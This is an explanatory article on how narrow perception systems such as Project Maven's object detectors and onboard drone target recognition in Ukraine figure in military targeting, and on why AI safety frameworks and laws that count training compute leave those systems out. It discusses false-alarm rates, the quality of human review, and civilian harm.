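# Frontier AI safety frameworks and the perception systems that select military targets

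## How a target is chosen and which software takes part

Military targeting is the process of choosing what or whom to attack, checking that the attack is lawful and pairing the target with a weapon. Armed forces have long used software in this work. Since 2017, when the Pentagon set up Project Maven to speed its use of machine learning, they have added trained models that search drone and satellite images for vehicles, weapons and people. In recent years Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other AI companies have published safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test their frontier models for and what they do when they find one. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini. Much of the software that finds targets is smaller, does a single job and is made by other developers. Whether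 current rules for AI and for weapons apply to that software depends on what it does between the collection of sensor data and the strike.

American doctrine describes two ways of targeting. In deliberate targeting, staff work three or four days ahead, mostly on fixed sites such as barracks. In dynamic targeting, they respond, sometimes within minutes, to targets that turn up during the day's operations, such as a truck carrying a ballistic missile. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides dynamic targeting into six steps that can overlap: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

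### From sensor to track

A sensor has to pass over the truck before any software can find it. The Air Force tells its commanders not to task sensors without an idea of what they may collect, so staff point drones, radar aircraft and satellites at places where they expect targets. If they expect targets in the wrong places, the mistake is hard to correct later, because software can't detect a truck in an area that no sensor covered.

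The images then go to an object detector, a trained vision model that marks where objects of a given class appear in a picture and gives each mark a confidence score. Whoever runs the detector sets a confidence threshold, and the software raises an alarm only for marks that score above it. An alarm where there is no launcher is a false positive, and a launcher that sets off no alarm is a false negative, or miss. Precision, as Google defines it for developers, is the share of alarms that are correct. Recall is the share of real launchers that the detector finds. Raising the threshold usually removes false alarms and adds misses, so precision goes up and recall goes down.

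Precision also depends on how rare the object is. A detector might find 90% of launchers and raise a false alarm on 5% of other trucks. On a test set of 100 launchers and 100 other trucks, it would give 90 true alarms and 5 false ones, a precision of about 95%. Over a province with 100 launchers among 10,000 trucks, the same detector would give 90 true alarms and 495 false ones, a precision of about 15%.

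The same drop occurs in working systems. *Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers* (Pinelo, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) describes a small classifier that searches satellite radar images for a kind of ocean wave. Its precision was 0.794 on a balanced test and 0.192 in use, where about one scene in twenty held a wave. At a threshold of 0.5, it found 96% of the waves and sent 26,472 false alarms to the experts who check its output. Raising the threshold to 0.8 reduced the false alarms to 6,193, but the classifier then found only 82% of the waves.

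A detector's accuracy also depends on where it is used. In *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) set a standard detector's threshold to allow a fixed rate of false alarms at one location in mountain search imagery, then ran it at locations it had not seen. It produced 1.7 to 3.4 times as many false alarms as intended. They also describe a real search for a missing person in which a detector with 78.6% precision and 84% recall on its benchmark labelled bushes and rocks as people and gave no useful lead across 18,759 frames. These are civilian tests, and a military detector trained on the terrain where it will fly may do better. But an accuracy figure is of little use to a commander if it leaves out the terrain and how rare the target is.

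Setting the threshold means weighing missed detections against false alarms. Pinelo and colleagues put precision first because the satellite passes over the same spot every 12 days and a missed wave will appear again. When the target is a missile launcher, a missed detection may allow a launch, while a false alarm puts something harmless, such as a farmer's truck, into the targeting chain.

Detecting a truck does not establish whose it is. The Air Force uses three levels of identification: whether the object is friend, foe or neutral; what type of platform it is; and, where possible, its intent. The identification software may be another trained model or a set of hand-written rules, such as a program that labels a radar track by its speed, height and reply to an identification signal. Hand-written rules fail in cases their author left out, and they fail the same way every time. A wrong label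 can be harder to catch than a false alarm because the object is real and later sensors will confirm that it is there.

Tracking software links detections from one moment to the next, so that the truck keeps its label as it moves. If the link breaks, crews may have to go back to the fix step and perhaps start the search again. It is worse if nobody notices the break, as when two trucks drive under a bridge and the software gives the launcher's label to the other one. Sensor fusion combines reports from several sensors into one track that estimates what the object is and where it is. This can expose a labeling mistake if a second camera or a radio intercept contradicts the label. But if the software wrongly joins a phone signal from one house to an image of the house next door, the merged track looks better supported than either report alone.

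### From track to strike

Staff need a record of each target they plan to strike. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), the American manual on joint targeting, each potential target should have an electronic folder filed under an identifier from a national database, and each precise aimpoint has its own code and three-dimensional coordinate. An ordinary database with no AI can hold these records. A wrong entry can do as much harm as a detector's error and last far longer, because each later step starts from it. The entry for a building may be years old. In February 2026, the US struck a school in the Iranian city of Minab. An analyst had flagged a change at the site in 2019, but in a tool with no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

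Staff then check and rank the targets. Intelligence agencies can vet a target that the commander thinks analysts may have mischaracterized, but this vetting is optional and the agencies' reply does not bind the commander. A validation board checks whether the target fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which limit when forces may fire. Units nominate targets from the validated lists, and staff combine the nominations into a single ranked list for the commander to approve. The list often has a cut line where the available forces run out. Schools and hospitals belong on a separate no-strike list.

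Scoring models and optimization programs can rank candidate targets. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that the ranking affects which candidates the staff see and concentrate on.

Language models, which read and write text and now often images, can help here too. They pull names and places out of reports, answer analysts' questions and summarize the files on a site. In *Measuring the Machines that Kill*, Van Roo warns that when those files are out of date, a fluent summary can hide an empty field or a date of 2013 that would be obvious on a dashboard. He runs a defence AI company and worked around Project Maven from 2018 to 2020. He presents this as a known risk that nobody is measuring, and does not claim that it caused any particular strike.

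A person then has to approve the strike. Staff check it against the no-strike list and the rules of engagement and estimate the likely harm to civilians. Software can help with this step too. *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes Target Workbench, an application for targeting officers with an optional AI feature that flags possible civilians for the officer to confirm or reject. But reviewers mostly see what the earlier steps have passed to them, so they can check a false record carefully and still approve the strike. Blanchard and Bruun also point to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement, which can turn the reviewer into a passive approver.

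Some weapons fly to a stored coordinate, so an error in that coordinate can send them to the wrong place. Others, including some drones in Ukraine, carry a seeker, which is a sensor with its own software for recognizing an object and locking on to it. A false positive from that software can kill people without anyone having a chance to catch the error.

Blanchard and Bruun compare decision-support systems with autonomous weapon systems by whether a person must act on the software's output before an error causes harm. A decision-support system is software that proposes, ranks or describes targets for people who then decide, so its errors cause harm only if a person acts on them. Under US policy, a weapon system is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets with no more input from an operator after someone has switched it on, so its errors cause harm directly. The same system can be either,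 depending on its mode. The Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator fires, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages the target by itself.

### Narrow systems and frontier models

Object detectors, radar classifiers and seekers are narrow perception systems, which are software built for one sensing task, whether engineers trained it on data or wrote it by hand. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* contrasts models trained for a single task with foundation models, which learn broad patterns and suit many uses. Frontier models are usually the most capable foundation models.

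Narrow systems can be very small. The standard detector in Venkat and Anjali's tests has 2.6 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and the wave classifier of Pinelo and colleagues has 34,465. The small computers that drones carry often run detectors of this kind. They are also fast. According to Van Roo, a dedicated detector processes more than 80 images a second, while a language model takes seconds for each one.

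A system can be narrow without being a perception system, though. Lavender, which the Israeli military has reportedly used in Gaza, scores people from records about them and does not observe the battlefield. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) note in *Mind the Gap* that it is not a foundation model either.

Other vision models are less narrow. Open-vocabulary detectors look for any object a user names in words, and *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) reports tests of several on aerial images. OWLv2 gave 2.2 false alarms for every true detection. Grounding DINO gave few false alarms but missed too much to be useful for covering an area. A rule drafted for computer vision would not apply to Lavender, and a rule drafted for frontier models would apply to neither Lavender nor the detector on a drone.

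### The dispute over where safety attention goes

Critics of current AI policy argue that safety efforts focus on language models while other software selects the people killed in strikes. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that the debate has focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and on the computing power used to train a model. They write that those measures do not apply to narrow models built for specific military tasks.

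In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Dorsey, who teaches international law, argue that company red lines on fully autonomous weapons draw attention away from the decision-support tools already in use. They also argue that the laboratories' safety tests leave out the law of war, and that testing should cover the whole system: the model, its data, the operators, the chain of command and the pace of work.

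Both papers raise substantial concerns about the military use of commercial foundation models. Neither goes as far as claiming that narrow detectors receive the least scrutiny and largely determine which targets are selected, so that claim needs its own evidence.

Company frameworks were written for a different danger than the selection of military targets. For instance, companies use them to assess whether a general model could help someone build a biological weapon, which a truck detector cannot do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) confirms that the frameworks concentrate on a subset of risks and typically set no explicit quantitative risk thresholds of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power.

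On this view, weapons have their own rules, and civilian AI law often deliberately excludes them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found defence exemptions across its sample and cites the European Union's AI Act as the clearest case. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also excludes military uses from its scope, though it calls them an important part of AI safety governance.

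The reply works only if the separate rules exist and cover the software in question. That is hard to establish because, according to the mapping study, governments often do not publish their defence rules, and an outsider cannot tell whether a rule is unpublished or does not exist.

### A test for strikes and four questions for rules

When a strike goes wrong, it is useful to ask which component determined the target's identity or aimpoint, and whether a correct output from that component would have changed the result. Components include databases and people. If a detector labels a tractor as a launcher and everyone downstream accepts the label, a correct label would have prevented the mistake, so the detector is the component to examine. If a detector correctly outlines a building that an outdated record lists as a barracks, a better detector would not have prevented the mistake.

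A language model's summary is a harder case. If a record is false, an accurate summary repeats its error about the building, but a summary that included the date of the last check might have stopped the reviewer. The test also misses the harm caused when software supplies targets faster than staff can examine them, and applying it requires facts that armed forces seldom release.

For a set of rules, four questions do similar work:

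- Does the rule apply to a narrow perception system? Its scope may turn on training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), on generality, or on whether the software counts as a weapon.
- Does it demand measured performance, such as precision and recall under stated conditions, or only that the system be "reliable"?
- Who checks? It may be the developer, the military that buys the system, or someone independent of both.
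- Can it stop fielding? A review whose result a commander may set aside differs from one that has to end in approval before anyone can use the system.

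## Project Maven's object detectors

Project Maven's detectors are the best-documented narrow perception systems in American targeting, although most of the documentation is second-hand. The Pentagon classifies the program's budget and exempts its records from Freedom of Information requests. Much of the public history therefore comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who interviewed hundreds of people for her book *Project Maven* (2026), and from the reviews and interviews that followed.

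### From drone video to the Maven Smart System

By 2017 American drones were filming far more than analysts could watch. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes five people who stared at drone feeds all day and still missed a lot. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel at the Pentagon, proposed having software watch some of the footage. According to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a colleague of Cukor's paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone footage. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever one kind of object appeared. Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, saw a demonstration of it and approved Project Maven in April 2017.

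Video analysis also looked like a safe place to begin. According to an early article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, AI experts had advised the Pentagon to pick a narrow problem with plenty of data, where no lives were at stake and an occasional failure would do little damage. That reasoning no longer holds once a detector's output can lead to a strike, rather than only point an analyst to a stretch of video. Officials publicly presented Maven as an intelligence tool, but Manson concludes from her interviews that its founders meant it for targeting from the start.

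The first detectors reached the field at the end of 2017. They examined each video frame separately and found an object in some frames but missed it in others, so the marks on the screen flickered. Manson told Hendrix in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026) that special operators in Somalia soon stopped using the detectors. The Maven team then sent someone who understood drone analysis to work with the operators on details such as whether to mark a person with a box or with a blob that might hide a weapon on his shoulder. During a later raid, a detector marked someone hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen.

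Google, which supplied some of the early algorithms, let its contract lapse after employees protested in 2018. Another company maintained those algorithms until Apple bought it in early 2020 and stopped the work. Cukor meanwhile turned to Palantir, a data-analysis company, for a screen that could show detections beside other intelligence, and Palantir's prototype became the Maven Smart System. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the think tank CSIS, distinguishes Maven, the wider program that still produces detectors, from the Smart System, the platform that displays their output. By 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.

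After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to send the Ukrainians the time, elevation and approximate location of possible Russian targets. It sent 70 on some days and 267 on its busiest day. The detectors performed poorly in snow and on Russian tanks, so the team had technology companies retrain them overnight, partly on satellite images of the long column of tanks heading for Kyiv.

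In January 2023 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which turns satellite and aerial images into intelligence, took over Maven's imagery work, including the detectors. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office managed the text functions and paid for the Smart System's licenses. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that all oversight of the Smart System move to that office. When DefenseScoop (2026) asked how this handover differed from the earlier one, a Pentagon official declined to answer, citing operations security. One organization can therefore build a detector while another runs the software soldiers use to act on its output, and outsiders can't easily tell which is responsible for a mistake.

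### How a detector learns and where its output goes

A detector learns from thousands of images in which people have drawn boxes around objects and given each box a class, such as truck or person. During training, software compares the model's predicted boxes with the ones people drew and adjusts the model's parameters to shrink the difference. After many rounds, the model can mark objects in images that nobody has labelled. A single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of Manson's book. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* mentions a planned labelling contract worth more than $700 million.

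The choice of training images limits what the model can recognize. Some early Maven algorithms labelled clouds as flying school buses, and in Afghanistan in 2018 the software marked trees as people and rocks as buildings. In Ukraine, tanks that had lost their turrets confused the detectors. When the team tried to build a submarine detector, it found that the right images did not exist because the hard drives on the Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft were wiped after every mission.

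By 2021–22 Maven had more than 1,500 algorithms, which the team cut to about two dozen for Ukraine. An accuracy figure for "Maven" is therefore hard to interpret, because accuracy varies with the model, the kind of image and the location.

The Smart System shows each detection from a trained model in a yellow box on the video or satellite image, and an analyst can confirm or reject the label. A user can then select the object as a target, compare available aircraft or other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the strike and watch the result, all on the same platform. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. Those transfers were slow and could introduce errors in the coordinates, but each one also gave someone a chance to notice that a detection was wrong.

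Manson reported in 2023 and 2024 that the Smart System's developers counted six points in the decision cycle where a person took part. Computers were replacing people at three of them, but a person still made the final decision to strike.

### What the published figures measure

No single public document collects Maven's accuracy figures. The numbers below come from Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, reviews of Manson's book, and Toh and Ayoub (2026) in *The Business of Military AI*, who report a comparison that Bloomberg published in 2024.

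| Date and conditions | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017, video from ScanEagle drones | About 80% | Accuracy in identifying people, vehicles and types of building | Trajectory Magazine |
| Early use in Somalia | More than half wrong | Share of detections that were incorrect | Kraus |
| Afghanistan, then the Philippines, no date given | 70%, then 30% | "Success rate", undefined | *Point, click, destroy* |
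| Ukraine, long after the first use there | 10 per square kilometer | Incorrect detections | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Published 2024, near-perfect conditions | Maven about 60%, soldiers 84% | Correct identification of a tank | Toh and Ayoub |
| Published 2024, falling snow | Maven 30% | Correct identification of a tank | Toh and Ayoub |

The first two rows seem to contradict each other, but they may describe different sites, since Trajectory Magazine places the first deployment in the Middle East and Manson places it in Somalia. They may also measure different things. A detector can name most real vehicles correctly and still raise more false alarms than true ones, because the share of real vehicles named correctly leaves out alarms where there was no object.

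The Bloomberg comparison has the same problem. Identifying a tank correctly 60% of the time seems to be a measure of recall, and a system with that score could raise a handful of false alarms or many thousands. The comparison does show that soldiers did better at the time and that snow halved the system's score. However, Airwars' later account, *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), gives the low figure as below 30% and connects it with desert terrain. Snow is more likely, because *Point, click, destroy* also reports that the algorithms struggled with it in Ukraine.

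Toh and Ayoub also cite a 2021 Air Force test of a different target recognition system, which detected missile threats correctly only 25% of the time. The test footage came from a different angle than the training footage. The drop from Afghanistan to the Philippines has a similar cause, as people in the Philippines walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground.

Image models have improved a great deal since 2024, so the Bloomberg numbers are out of date, but newer ones are hard to find. According to NGA's page, Maven has improved its models "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance". If that is right, the 2024 result has reversed. The page doesn't give a score, the test conditions or a description of the people in the comparison.

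Officials have been more precise about Maven's speed than its accuracy. In May 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, said in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (2025) that the delay in running the models had shrunk by 80% in a year and that the agency was receiving millions of detections a day. He also said that a team of 20 using Maven had matched and even exceeded a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That comparison is about the efficiency of a whole staff, and it would be the same if the faster team chose a higher share of wrong targets. No accuracy figure for Maven from 2025 or 2026 appears to be public.

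In August 2024, NGA announced an accreditation pilot for models that analyze imagery, and by May 2025 it had accredited two. ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* reports that in 2026 the agency invited companies to submit computer vision models to a 90-day process. The scheme applies to narrow detectors, but it is weaker on the other three questions. Whitworth described criteria and a model card, a standard sheet of facts about a model, but named no minimum precision or recall. NGA does the checking itself, and its own Maven program uses one of the two accredited models. Whitworth also called the scheme an open invitation and promised that it would be lighter than an authority to operate, the approval that military software needs before it runs on a network. Accreditation may help a company win contracts, but he described nothing that would stop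 forces from using a detector without it.

### Rare targets and quick review

The missing false-alarm rates matter most when targets are rare. Suppose a detector searches images of 100,000 vehicles, 100 of which are missile launchers. It finds 90% of the launchers and wrongly marks 1% of the other vehicles as launchers.

- Among the 100 launchers, it raises 90 true alarms and misses 10.
- Among the 99,900 other vehicles, it raises 999 false alarms.
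- Its precision is 90 ÷ (90 + 999), or about 8%.

Eleven of every twelve alarms are wrong, although the detector handles 99% of ordinary vehicles correctly.

A very good reviewer who rejected 90% of the false alarms and kept every true one would leave about 100 false alarms beside the 90 true ones. Precision would rise to about 47%, so more than half the list would still be wrong. To reach 90% precision, the reviewer would have to reject 99% of the false alarms and still keep every true one. Reviewing the alarms cannot recover the 10 launchers that the detector missed.

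Staff can improve these odds before anyone looks at an alarm. If intelligence narrows the search to 10,000 vehicles that still include all 100 launchers, the same detector raises only 99 false alarms, and its precision is about 48% before review. A second check also helps if its mistakes are independent of the first. If it rejected 90% of the remaining false alarms, about 10 would be left, and precision would reach 90%. A radio intercept or a radar track is a better second check than another analyst looking at the same blurred image, because whatever fooled the first analyst may fool the second. Whitworth told Defense One (2025) that "you need to have layers" to distinguish combatants from others.

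One reviewer who spent two minutes on each of the 1,089 alarms in the example would need 36 hours, and a mobile launcher can travel far in that time. At 20 seconds each, the review would take six hours. An Israeli intelligence source quoted by Airwars said he spent 20 seconds on each target that the Lavender system proposed.

Whitworth said that Army leaders want units to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, counting both the targets they choose and the ones they dismiss. Airwars reports that Maven can already do this, but Whitworth's speech describes it as a goal. If 20 people shared the work equally and did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's attention. That might be enough for a clear image of a launcher in an open field, but it leaves little time to find out who owns a truck. If reviewers catch only half of the false alarms because they are rushed, precision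 in the example falls to about 15%.

CSIS maintains that the Smart System can speed up targeting decisions without losing rigor. The rate at which reviewers reject detections would help test that claim. In the example, a careful reviewer rejects more than 80% of what the detector proposes. One officer told Manson about agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." The detections may have been excellent, the search may already have been so narrow that most alarms were real, or the review may have become a formality. An armed force could find out which by logging every rejection and later checking a sample of the accepted detections against better evidence.

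The example's numbers are invented, and a good military detector may have a false-positive rate well below 1%. But the one field figure that counts false alarms by area is ten incorrect detections per square kilometer, which would produce 10,000 in a search of 1,000 square kilometers. That figure probably covers every kind of object, not only launchers. Upgraded versions of Maven still helped the Ukrainians find mobile missile launchers and air-defense radars, and a Ukrainian officer told Manson that the impact "was huge", according to David in the *Literary Review*. A detector with low precision can be useful if it points trained people to places they would never have searched and they have time to look.

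### Strikes in Iraq, Syria and Yemen

On the night of February 2, 2024, after a drone attack on an American base in Jordan, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that month that the military had been using computer vision "to identify where there might be threats". Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm in war, describes Moore's statement as the first time the US military publicly connected machine learning with particular strikes. Toh and Ayoub report that US forces have also used Maven to identify targets in Yemen, and *Point, click, destroy* reports that it spotted rocket launchers there.

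One of the February strikes hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few meters away. The Pentagon later accepted that it had killed a civilian that night and sent his family a letter of condolence. When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had contributed, a Central Command spokesperson first replied that there was no indication AI had been used at any point in the targeting. The spokesperson then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among the 85 that Moore had described.

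Those answers make it impossible to tell which component failed. If a detector had mistaken the car for something else, a correct label could have prevented the strike. If the car was the intended target and the crew did not see al-Rawi, a better label for the car would not have helped, but software that spotted people nearby might have saved him. Airwars has read hundreds of American civilian harm assessments and found that they do not examine the technology used to choose targets. Some people told Manson that the Smart System should make investigations easier, because it tags every piece of data so that investigators can trace a decision back to its sources. Central Command's reply suggests that in 2024 either no such trail existed for these strikes or nobody consulted it.

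There is also a serious case that detectors could protect civilians. Just before one American drone strike, an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to see him. When the Maven team later tested its software on the same video, it found him in less than a second. In 2021, a US drone strike that did not use Maven killed ten civilians in Kabul. A member of the Maven team argued that they would have lived if the military had put AI on its drone feeds sooner, though nobody can test that claim now. The consequences of an error depend on the detector's job. When software looks for civilians near a target, a false alarm pauses the strike, while a miss can kill someone. Such a detector should run at a low threshold, which would be reckless in a detector that proposes targets.

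### Where general models come in

The detectors described so far learned a fixed set of classes from labelled images. General models now work alongside them, mostly processing their output. The Smart System's first language model was Anthropic's Claude. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at NGA, told Manson that such models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections. An NGA official told her that language models had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

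Accounts differ on whether these language models also find targets. Manson told Bateman that they do not, but that they speed up the steps that lead to a quick decision. Shoker and Dorsey write that American forces used them in Iran to identify and prioritize targets. Both accounts can be right if "identify" includes choosing from a list that detectors and analysts have already compiled. A language model used this way would not add false launchers to the 1,089 alarms in the example, but it could determine which ones a hurried reviewer sees first.

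General models may also replace the detectors. A vision-language model, which accepts both pictures and text, can look for whatever a user describes, so nobody has to label 10,000 images for each new class. This makes it attractive for finding weapons that appear in only a few photographs. NGA plans to use generative AI to discover new types of objects, and Whitworth said in 2025 that the agency was starting to train the best commercial models on its own reporting.

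There is less evidence that general models have replaced Maven's detectors. Open-vocabulary detectors have done poorly on aerial images, and general models are still slow. NGA also still pays for the older approach. In June 2025 the satellite imagery company Maxar announced a contract to supply the agency with automated detections of aircraft, ships, ground vehicles and railcars (Maxar, 2025). Whitworth described an NGA tool that lets soldiers train a new image model in the field in hours or days, where it used to take months. If narrow detectors become that quick to train, armed forces will have less reason to give them up and may end up with more models than any accreditation office can test.

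The division between narrow and general models still fits most of what is publicly known about Maven, but it is becoming a poor basis for a rule. Developers can fine-tune a general vision model on labelled pictures of tanks to produce a detector with a single job. They can also use a large model to label the images that train a small one. The small model then learns the large one's mistakes but is too small to fall under any rule about frontier models. A rule for any component that labels objects for targeting would cover both cases.

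A model that accepts any phrase is harder to test than a detector with a fixed list of classes. With a dozen classes, testers can measure precision and recall for each class on each kind of terrain where the detector will work, but without a list they have to guess what soldiers will type. If a soldier types "military vehicles", the model also determines whether that includes a pickup truck with a gun mount, or the same truck without one. With a fixed list, the people who labelled the images made that choice, and a reviewer could look it up.

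## Drones with onboard target recognition in Ukraine, and laws that count training compute

Project Maven sends its detections to a screen, where an analyst can reject them. In Ukraine, both armies also put recognition software on the drones themselves, and in the last seconds of an attack there may be nobody who can correct it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) estimates that drones now carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides. A pilot steers most of them by live video over a radio link, so each army tries to jam the other's links.

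### How a drone stays on its target

Russian units place portable jammers around valuable equipment, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025). Each jammer blocks radio signals for 200 to 300 meters, so the pilot loses control during the final approach. Hills and buildings can also break the link. The video may reach the pilot two or three seconds late, which makes a moving vehicle very hard to hit.

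Small vision programs on the drone can guide it to a target despite radio jamming. The pilot flies to within sight of the target and marks it in the video. The software stores the appearance of the marked patch, searches the next image for the closest match and works out how far that match lies from the drone's heading. The flight controls turn the drone to close the gap, and the cycle repeats many times a second. The computing happens on board, so jamming that starts after the pilot has marked the target has little effect.

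In this mode the software can follow a target without identifying it. Russia's Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone, homes in on whatever moving, high-contrast object its operator has locked on to. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026) reports that it does not classify objects as tanks or trucks. If the operator locks on to an ambulance by mistake, the software will follow the ambulance. This kind of tracker can also switch from the chosen vehicle to a similar one beside it.

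Other drones carry a detector that searches the video and marks possible targets for the pilot. In *Знайшов – уразив* ("Found it, hit it"), Martyshchenko's report for Radio Svoboda, a Ukrainian soldier says the AI detects a target from a kilometer away and puts a square on it when the pilot may not see it. The pilot may then approve an attack on something too small to recognize. Maven's reviewers have the same problem, but they usually have more time.

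A drone can also search an area and attack whatever its detector accepts, even if no person has seen the object. American policy would count such a drone as an autonomous weapon system. If the pilot picks the wrong target, the error is the pilot's. If the detector marks the wrong target and the pilot agrees, both have made the error. If nobody reviews the mark, only a correct label from the detector could have prevented the strike. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) notes that the same munition may move between human-authorized and AI-executed modes depending on the mission. An inspector therefore could not tell from the hardware alone how a unit had used it.

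### What each army has fielded

Most of the figures below come from CSIS studies that Kateryna Bondar wrote or co-wrote, based largely on interviews with soldiers and manufacturers and on open sources. Manufacturers benefit from reporting good numbers, and neither army publishes test results that could be used to check them.

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI guidance, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. Breaking Defense (2025) reported Bondar's estimate that the military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, or about a million, to have AI guidance. Actual deliveries may have been much lower. One of the most widely used Ukrainian systems, VGI-9, takes over after the pilot confirms a target, and its developers claim it can hit vehicles moving at up to 80 km/h. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a guidance module for $50 to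 $100 that dozens of drone manufacturers have adopted. In a demonstration for CSIS, the pilot flipped a switch while looking at a moving truck, a red square appeared around the truck, and the software took over.

In *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, Kakissis (2026) reported for NPR that by October 2026 the company was flying a drone with its TFL-1 module at a test site in central Ukraine. She also reported President Volodymyr Zelenskyy's warning that AI might be directing battlefield decisions by 2027. In September 2026, the Ukrainian news agency UNN reported in *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* ("Without GPS or a constant link") that the technology could not yet fully replace the operator.

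The best-known figures for how well onboard guidance works come from a 2025 CSIS study, which reports that the guidance raised the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. CSIS describes this as a three- to fourfold gain, but the ranges allow anything from 3.5 to 8 times. Very skilled operators reach 30–50% without the guidance, so their gain would be between 1.4 and 2.7 times. The figures fit another claim in the study, that a target now takes one or two drones instead of eight or nine. A unit needs about eight drones per hit at a 12% success rate and 1.3 at 75%.

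CSIS also notes that Ukrainian forces expect these drones to strike within a "reasonable radius", so a drone may hit a tank but miss the spot needed to destroy it. A hit rate measures whether the drone struck the object that a person or software had selected, so a strike on a selected civilian truck would also count as a hit.

The clearest figures on Russian drones are for the Molniya, which volunteers first built in garages before the government paid to mass-produce it. In September 2025, Russian forces launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and roughly 400 Lancets, an older loitering munition (a drone that can wait in the air for a target and then dive into it). CSIS puts the Molniya's initial cost at around $300 and the Lancet's at around $50,000. Every Molniya now in mass production has the simple homing software.

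Sources disagree about how much the Lancet does by itself. Simmons-Edler and colleagues say the drone independently identifies its targets and reportedly has AI-based targeting. Ukrainian specialists who watched footage of a Lancet attacking a fast naval drone told CSIS that the flight path looked as if a person was steering. A Lancet operator, however, described an aid he called "Ira" that takes over in the final approach. CSIS traced the name to IRRA, software that the Lancet's maker, ZALA Aero, sells for inspecting energy infrastructure and spotting fires, so the weapon's guidance software may share its origins with a civilian tool.

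Russia's V2U is the strongest candidate for a drone that selects its own targets. Ukrainian military intelligence published an account of it in June 2025. Long War Journal reported the account in *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025), but cautioned that it might not be true. CSIS later found support for it in the wreckage. V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had mobile-network modems, but those from October and November had none, so nobody could have steered them remotely. The drones carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer for running neural networks, and reportedly a trained version of YOLOv5, an object detector that anyone can download.

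The missing modem shows that no operator could call off the attack. It is weaker evidence about how the software picks its targets, because the same cameras and computer could guide a drone to a place that staff chose before launch. CSIS says the detector recognizes vehicles, infrastructure and human activity by contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification". That is an odd description of a trained detector, which normally outputs a class label.

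In the most worrying incident, in May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled them and attacked together. But V2Us still had modems a month later, so an operator may have redirected them. In April 2026 CSIS concluded that Russia had "likely fielded" a fully autonomous system, but in June it wrote that nobody had yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy, though the V2U came closest. The June paper uses a stricter standard, which also requires a drone to plan its own route and choose how to strike.

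### Decoys, weather and unfamiliar ground

Both armies put out inflatable tanks and fake artillery and camouflage their real equipment. CSIS reports that recognition software can identify some decoys that fool people. But a model trained to reject one decoy may still accept a newer one, and CSIS also reports that developers must keep retraining their models on recent footage as the deceptions change.

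A drone that mistakes a decoy for a real target is usually wasted, but one that mistakes an ordinary vehicle for a military one can kill civilians. The software of ZIR System, a Ukrainian company, can identify tanks, artillery, infantry, trucks, minivans and "civilian automobiles", among other classes, and lock on from a kilometer away. A class for civilian cars could keep a drone away from them, or let it attack them when soldiers are inside. Neither the list of classes nor a high accuracy score shows which it does. Telling friend from foe is also harder in this war because both armies drive Soviet-designed tanks.

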